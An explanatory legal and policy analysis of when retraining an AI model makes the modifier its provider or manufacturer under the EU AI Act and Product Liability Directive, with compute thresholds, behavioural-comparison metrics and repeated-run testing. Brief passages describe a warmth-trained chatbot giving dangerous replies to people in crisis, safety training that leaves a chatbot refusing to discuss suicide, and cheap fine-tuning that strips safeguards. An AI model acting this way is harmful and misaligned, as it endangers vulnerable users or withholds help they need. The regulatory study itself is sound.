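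California gives developers' own updates more legal weight. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer adds to an earlier model. The law does not define "substantially modified", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A large update by OpenAI could therefore require new disclosures in California and still count as the same model in the EU. The Californian law does not apply to the companion company's model,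 which is much too small.

### How things stand in December 2026

The rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules will apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to safety components and products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The delay covers Article 25, so a company that substantially modifies a hiring system today does not become its provider under that article.

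Systems already on the market before those dates come under the high-risk regime only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though special rules apply to public authorities. A vendor that retrained an old hiring system on new rankings in 2028 would need to know whether it had significantly changed the system's design, as well as whether it had made a substantial modification.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order changes or a recall, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

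Enforcement seems to be at an early stage. The main action reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) is a request to OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. The newsletter also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to ensure that such requests are followed, if necessary, by evaluations, removals from the market and fines. More relevant to the companion company, a forum that advises on the Act discussed AI companions in November as a possible subject for future work.

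The Commission has also announced guidelines on substantial modification, which should eventually settle some of the disputed cases. CERRE described them as forthcoming in June 2026. Mondaq lists newer guidance on high-risk classification and transparency but none on modification, and Uuk mentions none among the developments reported on 24 November. These two omissions weakly suggest that the Commission had not published the guidelines by then.

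### Liability for a modified product

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, requires manufacturers to compensate people for damage from defective products, even if the manufacturers weren't negligent. It covers software, including AI systems, and the damage can include medically recognised harm to psychological health. The directive applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the previous rules.

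Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, counts as its manufacturer. The companion company is already a manufacturer because it develops its app and sells it under its own name. The rule matters more to a firm that takes someone else's finished chatbot, retrains it and supplies it to customers. Under the directive's recitals, a product that an update has substantially modified also counts as newly supplied at the time of the update, so the new rules could cover a 2025 chatbot after a major retraining in 2027.

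Article 4(18) defines a substantial modification in two ways. If product-safety rules set a threshold, that threshold applies. For a high-risk AI system, this would probably be the one in Article 3(23) of the AI Act. If those rules set no threshold, the test closely resembles the Blue Guide's. The modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also change the nature of the hazard, create a new hazard or increase the risk.

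A modifier probably could not rely on the one-third criterion for general-purpose models, because the European Commission expressly limits its guidelines to the AI Act and excludes other EU laws, "including on liability". A court would probably use the test based on performance and risk, which does not depend on compute. If warmth training used 0.05% of the original compute but raised the rate of dangerous replies to people in crisis from 2% to 6%, it would fall far below the one-third criterion and could still be a substantial modification under the directive.

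Under the directive, someone who becomes a manufacturer only by modifying a product can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification didn't affect. This works well for a machine, since a workshop that replaced a van's engine can point out that the brakes failed. A company that had retrained a language model would find this much harder to prove, because the same weights produce every answer. The company would have to show that the harmful answer came from something its training didn't change, perhaps by giving the original model the same conversation many times and finding that it replied just as badly.

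## Whether feedback training counts as a substantial modification

Hacker and Holweg think that the companion company's warmth training would generally be a substantial modification. Their argument has five steps:

1. Feedback training changes a model's weights.
2. This can reshape how the model trades one value off against another.
3. Reshaped trade-offs can make the model riskier in sensitive situations.
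4. A modification that substantially raises at least one relevant risk is substantial, and whoever makes it becomes a provider.
5. Until tests show that the risk profile has stayed stable, the modifier must count as a new provider.

Steps 2 and 3 describe what training can do, which is only a reason to check the model. Hacker and Holweg's conclusion that feedback training generally makes the modifier a provider depends on step 5, which puts the burden of proof on the company. They reverse that burden for light supervised fine-tuning (SFT), treating a small run as insubstantial unless a review of its likely consequences reveals a major risk.

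Hacker and Holweg read the Product Liability Directive as borrowing the AI Act's idea of a substantial modification. In their view, a new provider would therefore normally become a manufacturer as well, liable for injuries that the modified model causes.

### Whether the training raises risk

Feedback training changes a model's weights but may barely change its values. Bhatia and colleagues found little drift with popular sets of rankings but large shifts, at least under DPO, with rankings written to separate two sides. Warmth rankings are closer to the second kind, so the claim about trade-offs is plausible for the companion company. A firm that uses the same method but ranks answers by whether their tables line up properly has much less reason to expect a change in caution, though Hacker and Holweg's default covers both firms.

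The evidence doesn't support a more lenient default for SFT either. SFT made a small model recommend urgent care less often, and in OLMo 2 1B it changed the weights about 20 times as much as preference training did. Hacker and Holweg would count the medical example as a substantial modification anyway, because they treat fine-tuning on biased or risky data as substantial however little compute it takes. It would be more consistent to judge rankings by their contents too.

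Another objection is that feedback training often makes models safer. Hacker and Holweg themselves describe it as a way to make a model put more weight on safety, helpfulness or ethical guidelines. OpenAI reported large improvements in ChatGPT's replies to people in distress after its October 2025 update, though it isn't clear how much of that came from preference training. If most feedback training reduces risk, a default that assumes it increases risk will usually be wrong.

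A default assumption of higher risk can be worth having even if it is usually wrong. Suppose one in twenty training runs for warmth seriously worsens replies to people in crisis. The assumption would be wrong 95% of the time, but it could still prevent a lot of harm if checking takes little effort.

Hacker and Holweg's word "stable" is most sensibly read as requiring the company to show that its model is no worse. Read literally, it would penalise a company for making its model much safer, because that also changes the risk profile. They can't mean this, since elsewhere they limit substantial modifications to those that create a new risk profile or make the old one substantially worse.

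### Whether a rule for high-risk systems reaches models

Article 25 of the AI Act makes someone who modifies an AI system its provider only if the system is high-risk. The legislators could have written the same rule for general-purpose models, but they didn't. Hacker and Holweg concede that this suggests the legislators didn't want one, and that a court could find that the Act doesn't cover those who modify general-purpose models at all.

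Sun and colleagues collected 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models. They note that regulators often define a model only through its relation to a system, or define a subtype such as the general-purpose model without saying what a model is. Transferring a legal concept between systems and models is therefore riskier than it sounds.

Hacker and Holweg give three reasons for giving modifiers duties. The original provider often won't know that somebody has modified its model, so it makes little sense for that provider alone to have duties. Recital 109 mentions obligations along the value chain, which would be odd if only the original provider had any. And without duties for modifiers, a group could take one of the most advanced models, train it on hate speech from the message board 4chan, and release it without anyone having to assess the result.

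The European Commission has since accepted in its guidelines that a modifier can become a provider, so the remaining dispute is about when that happens. The hate-speech example is persuasive for models with systemic risk, whose providers must assess and reduce that risk. It is much less persuasive for the companion company's model, whose provider would mainly have to write documents.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, argue that regulation should ideally apply to a modifier only if two conditions hold. First, the modification has raised a risk to an unacceptable level, or is likely enough to have done so. Second, imposing duties on the modifier would meaningfully reduce that risk. Warmth training that endangers people in crisis could meet the first condition but fail the second, since a summary of training data doesn't make the model's replies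 safer. Hacker and Holweg seem to recognise this mismatch, and propose separate duties for substantial modifiers, centred on a proportionate evaluation of risk before release. Those duties would suit the companion company much better, but they aren't part of the current rules.

### What a compute threshold catches

The European Commission's one-third criterion is hard to reconcile with Hacker and Holweg's default, because ordinary preference training uses far less compute than the criterion requires. The criterion does have practical advantages. Williams and colleagues note that compute is relatively easy to measure and that a compute threshold tends to identify the modifiers with the most resources.

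They object that any particular threshold is somewhat arbitrary and that it misses changes that take little compute, such as a small amount of fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards. They also object that companies can avoid it by stopping just below the line or redesigning their training to need less compute. The companion company, for instance, could switch from PPO to DPO and perhaps get a similar chatbot with a fraction of the operations.

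Williams and colleagues still see a use for compute, because a high figure may indicate that the modifier has significantly improved the model's capabilities. Compute is a poor indicator, however, of whether a model has become less cautious. They suggest pairing a compute threshold with a general criterion about unacceptable risk, and give the example of a threshold set at 10% of the level that brings an original model within the rules. If that level were 10²³ FLOP, the figure the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models, the threshold would be 10²² FLOP, about three times what the companion company's run used.

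Hacker and Holweg, writing about the Commission's consultation draft, also accept the one-third threshold, but only because they would always combine it with an assessment of consequences. They disagree with the Commission mainly about modifications below the threshold. Under the Commission's criteria, a shift from caution to warmth in an ordinary model would be unlikely to count as a substantial modification if it fell below the threshold.

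### The cost of testing

A company that has to prove its model is no riskier must pay for the proof. Williams and colleagues warn that regulation often burdens small firms most, and that these firms may leave the market or not comply. Regulators would also have many more firms to supervise, and there may not be enough experts to do the safety work well. Hacker and Holweg would let small firms follow a lighter procedure, with a review of consequences, established codes of conduct and documentation templates, without changing their liability for injuries.

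The burden depends on what the company has to prove. Suppose it worries that the share of replies to people in crisis that are dangerous has risen from 2% to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 380 replies from each version of the model. Generating 760 replies costs almost nothing, and a small firm could manage to have someone qualified judge them.

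To test a whole risk profile of 20 kinds of harm, each as rare as this one, the company would need about 15,000 judged replies. Even if training had changed nothing, the company would have up to a 40% chance of finding an apparent worsening in at least one kind. A stricter significance threshold would reduce these false alarms but require even more replies.

A test that finds no difference also does not prove there is none. With 50 replies from each version, the company would usually find no significant difference even if the rate of dangerous replies had tripled. A rule that accepted such a result would reward companies for testing as little as possible. To avoid this, the rule would have to list the risks that matter and state how large an increase in each is tolerable, and Hacker and Holweg do neither.

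### Measuring the change in behaviour

Another approach is to compare the two models directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to do this. It is a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and does not represent the Commission's views.

The method they prefer uses capability profiles. An evaluator tests each model and gives it a level in each of four broad areas. As Sun and colleagues summarise them, these are attention (including search), comprehension and expression, the learning of abstract concepts, and reasoning with numbers and logic. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their levels. If training raises reasoning by 0.5 and lowers comprehension by 0.2, the distance is 0.7.

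Pacchiardi and colleagues chose the sum of the differences rather than the largest single difference because the sum captures gradual change. If twelve monthly updates each raise one level by 0.05, the total distance from the original is 0.6. A regulator who compared each version only with the one before would see only changes of 0.05.

None of the four levels measures caution, which is a problem for the companion company because its chatbot could give riskier advice about medicines while knowing exactly as much about them as before. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's capabilities may stay the same while its propensities, or what it tends to do, change along with its risk. They suggest adding a profile of propensities but leave that to future work.

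Their alternative is to compare the models answer by answer, using a measure called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025. Both models take the same multiple-choice test, and

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

To get the observed agreement, the evaluator multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option, adds up the products for each question and averages over all the questions. The result is the chance that the models pick the same option. Expected agreement is the chance that two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. If each question has k options and the models give the correct one average probabilities of a and b, it equals

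a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (k − 1).

Suppose the original and retrained models each answer 100 four-option questions with complete certainty. Each gets 80 right, and they give the same answer to 90. Observed agreement is 0.90 and expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65, so CAPA is 0.71. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean the agreement expected of two unrelated models. Ten answers changed, but the accuracy scores alone would not show this because both are 80%.

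This is closer to what Hacker and Holweg worry about. The result depends on the questions, so an evaluator could use only questions about people in crisis. But CAPA takes the same value whichever model came first, so safety training and its exact reversal get identical scores. It was also designed for multiple-choice tests, whereas a companion chatbot causes harm in free conversation.

CAPA can also fall well below 1 when an uncertain model is compared with itself. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 on half of a set of two-option questions and 0.1 on the other half. Its observed agreement with itself is 0.82 and its expected agreement is 0.5, so its CAPA is 0.64. A chatbot that splits its probability between a helpful answer and a cautious one could therefore look substantially modified when it hasn't changed. The evaluator would need to compare the original model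 with itself before drawing any conclusion.

Pacchiardi and colleagues think capability profiles suit the legal question better, because the Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can do. Their preference is reasonable for deciding whether a model is new, but the method they favour less is more useful for finding out whether a model has become more dangerous to a few vulnerable users.

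Because this testing takes effort, they also consider proxies, such as the money or compute spent on the modification, the amount and variety of data, and the size of the change to the weights. The one-third criterion is a proxy of this kind. They warn that a proxy needs to be validated by modifying many models to different degrees, measuring how much their capability profiles change, and checking whether the proxy predicted the change. One complication is that removing a skill is much easier than adding one, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects.

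Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for any of their measures. They regard setting thresholds as a choice for policymakers, who would also need data on how many modified models each threshold would cover.

### Compute and consequence scanning

Hacker and Holweg's test has two parts, the one-third criterion and consequence scanning, and failing either normally makes a company a provider. Consequence scanning is a structured review of what could go wrong and for whom. They take it from failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a product could fail and rate how severe, how frequent and how hard to detect each failure would be.

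The companion company's list might include "encourages a suicidal user to act", a harm as severe as any on the list but so rare that the usual average scores would be unlikely to reveal it. A careful team could write that item in an afternoon, before training begins. The method also works for changes that use no training compute, such as connecting a chatbot to a new set of documents.

It is less clear what counts as a major risk. Hacker and Holweg say that retrieval from an ordinary company archive typically raises none, while retrieval from the files of a nuclear oversight agency probably would. They argue that the builder of a maintenance assistant would not become a model provider even if the assistant retrieved out-of-date instructions and a worker was hurt or killed as a result. Their reasons are that the fault lies in the system, not the model, and that liability for negligence already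 gives the builder a reason to choose the right documents. They say only catastrophic consequences would justify more than negligence liability.

Yet they think a company that modifies a chatbot typically does become a provider if the chatbot occasionally gives suicidal advice, even though product liability and negligence law can cover a user's death as well as a worker's. They can fairly answer that feedback training alters the model itself. This explains why a rule about models might apply to the company, but it doesn't show that the rule would add much to the threat of lawsuits.

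After feedback training, Hacker and Holweg would typically want test results as well as a scan. The company would run the same tests on the original and modified models and compare the results. It would need access to the original, which is easy to get if the model is open. A customer who trains a model through a developer's online service depends on the developer to keep the old version available. Partly for this reason, Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of original models.

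### Five cases

The table applies the three tests to five cases. The middle column describes the likely measurement but gives no verdict, because Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold and nobody has measured these models this way. In the last column, Hacker and Holweg decide only the first case themselves, and the other four results come from applying their rules.

| Case | One-third criterion | Measured change in behaviour | Compute and consequence scanning |
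|---|---|---|---|
| Small preference run on a companion chatbot, with crisis cues left out | Not a provider (0.05% of the original compute) | Capabilities almost unchanged, answers to crisis questions perhaps very different | Provider, unless tests show that risk hasn't risen |
| Composer 2.5 | Provider, if the model is general-purpose (5.7 times the original compute) | Probably large, at least in programming and reasoning | Provider because of compute alone, unless there is extensive evidence to the contrary |
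| o1, post-trained by its own developer | Doesn't apply | Probably large | Probably a new model, with OpenAI as provider either way |
| Safety training by a modifier that reduces harmful answers | Not a provider, if the run is small | The same as for training that increases harmful answers equally | Not a provider, once tests confirm the improvement |
| Small monthly retraining, planned in advance | Not a provider | Unknown until each version exists | A new scan for each version |

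The tests disagree about the companion chatbot because they look at different things. The one-third criterion measures what went into the training, capability profiles measure skill, and Hacker and Holweg look at possible harm. Even on their view, leaving out the crisis cues doesn't settle the case, because the original model may have handled crises just as badly, and a good test would show that. (The company may have a simpler problem. Hacker and Holweg also argue that a firm becomes a provider if it puts its own name on somebody else's general-purpose model, even without any training. They suggest a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT" as a way out.)

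Compute is most decisive for Composer 2.5, provided that Cursor's figure is roughly right and the model is general-purpose. In its consultation document, the Commission's AI Office listed models that can only write code among those too narrow to qualify as general-purpose. Hacker and Holweg disagree. They argue that a model that writes code performs many tasks in many fields, because people use code in finance, health care, defence and almost everything else. They would call a coding model narrow only if it did something like correcting syntax or completing lines in one programming language. They also argue that one developer can usually reduce a risk at its source more cheaply than a thousand firms that build on the model.

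The dispute may not matter for Composer. The AI Office's example concerned models that can only code, but Composer 2.5 began as Kimi K2.5, whose maker had also trained it on vision and general reasoning. Only testing could show whether the model kept those abilities after Cursor's training. If it largely kept them, Composer is general-purpose on either view. If it lost them, the general-purpose rules would not apply to it under the AI Office's approach, however much compute Cursor used.

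OpenAI did all of o1's training itself. Under the Commission's final guidelines, a provider's later training belongs to the same model's lifecycle, so even Lambert's rough estimate of 40% for post-training would not make o1 a new model. The consultation draft would instead have used the one-third line to separate new models from new versions by the same developer. Hacker and Holweg support that use and would also consider whether a model behaves in a qualitatively different way, for example in how it reasons. By that standard, o1 was probably a new model. Pacchiardi and colleagues open with a similar example, a provider that develops a new version of its own model. OpenAI has a provider's duties on every view, so the classification mainly affects whether it must document a new model or update its documents for an old one.

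The safety-training case shows why the direction of a change matters. Neither CAPA nor the distance between capability profiles distinguishes improvement from deterioration, so a regulator who applied a fixed threshold to either would burden a firm for making a model much safer. Hacker and Holweg's rule avoids this problem but is harder to apply when the results are mixed. Suppose the training reduces scams, insults and false medical claims, but the chatbot now refuses to discuss suicide, leaving some users with nobody to turn to. If that substantially raises the risk to them, the modification should count as substantial, because one increased risk is enough. But Hacker and Holweg also say that a modification is insubstantial if it improves several kinds of risk and worsens one, as long as the improved ones matter most for the system's intended purpose. One could at least argue about which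 risks matter most for a companion app, but the test can't be applied to a general-purpose model, which, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, has no intended purpose.

The tests also differ on planned retraining. If the model were part of a high-risk hiring system, changes that the provider had planned and assessed in advance wouldn't count as a substantial modification. Hacker and Holweg borrow the definition that contains this exemption but leave the exemption out of their test. The omission makes some sense, because a general-purpose model never had a conformity assessment in which anyone could have planned the changes.

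Pacchiardi and colleagues consider whether a provider of a general-purpose model could get the same benefit by calculating in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change the model's behaviour. They know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will appear soon, because the effect of training depends on data the provider hasn't seen yet.

### One checkpoint or many runs

When a company tests its retrained model, it tests a checkpoint, which is the file of weights that one training run produced. This is the right thing to test if the company sells that file. But if it trains again, even with the same data and settings, random differences such as the order of the examples will produce a different model, and the first test's results may not apply to it.

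Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, measured how much this can matter. They define a recipe as everything except chance that determines the outcome of training. They combined nine language models with four training set sizes to make 36 recipes, and ran each one 59 times. Each run trained a detector to recognise made-up answers to questions, and a run failed if the detector's balanced accuracy was below 70%, where 50% is chance.

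One recipe had an average score of 88%, and most of its runs reached about 97%. But 12 of the 59 runs failed, several of them scoring close to chance. Testing a single good checkpoint would not have revealed that the next run had a one-in-five chance of failing. Of the 27 recipes whose average passed the 70% mark, 15 failed in more than one run in ten.

Developers rarely publish the information needed to determine this. Choi and colleagues examined the model cards (the descriptions that accompany published models) of 300 widely downloaded fine-tuned models. Only three cards included results from more than one training run, and none listed how often runs failed.

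They propose that developers publish a recipe card stating how many runs they made, how many failed, and an upper limit on the true failure rate. If a recipe failed 10% of the time, the chance of 22 runs in a row without a failure would be 0.9 to the power of 22, or just under 10%. So 22 clean runs support the claim, with 90% confidence, that the recipe fails less than 10% of the time. After five clean runs, the upper limit at the same confidence is 37%. A developer needs 459 clean runs to show a failure rate below 1% with 99% confidence.

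This is practical for their small detectors, as 59 runs took between 7 minutes and 2.6 hours. The companion company would pay more, even if it reused its rankings. If each run cost $10,000 in computing, 22 runs would cost $220,000, and somebody would have to test all 22 models.

The evidence also comes from a different kind of training. Most runs used SFT-style training to turn a model into a detector, and a run failed if the detector didn't work. In the one recipe where a model had to write answers, 7 of 59 runs failed. None of the experiments used preference training or measured caution, so their failure rates can't be applied to warmth training. The urgent-care experiment gave similar results with three random seeds, which is mildly reassuring, but by the same calculation, three consistent runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 54%.

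Repeated runs also make it easy to choose a version that tested well by chance. Suppose the company trains ten versions, all of which give dangerous replies to 4% of crisis messages, and tests each on 100 messages. There is about a 60% chance that at least one version will show a rate of 1% or less. If the company releases that version and reports that result, it will understate the true rate, which is still 4%. Choi and colleagues recommend confirming the chosen version's result on data that wasn't used to choose it.

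They think recipe cards would suit planned retraining, since a plan has to describe versions that don't exist yet. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system describes planned changes in its technical documentation. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for changing a medical device together with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no new application. Neither regime explicitly requires a failure rate, but a provider could state one as the standard its retraining has to meet.

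But the limit holds only while the data stay the same. One training procedure never failed in 59 runs on questions and answers, but it failed in 20 of 29 runs when Choi and colleagues applied it to dialogues. This fits the doubts of Pacchiardi and colleagues about calculating the effects of training in advance. A company that collects new rankings every month changes its training data every month, so last month's runs are of little use in predicting the result. Judging 380 crisis replies from each new version before release would cost far less than 22 training runs, and it would test the model that people will use.
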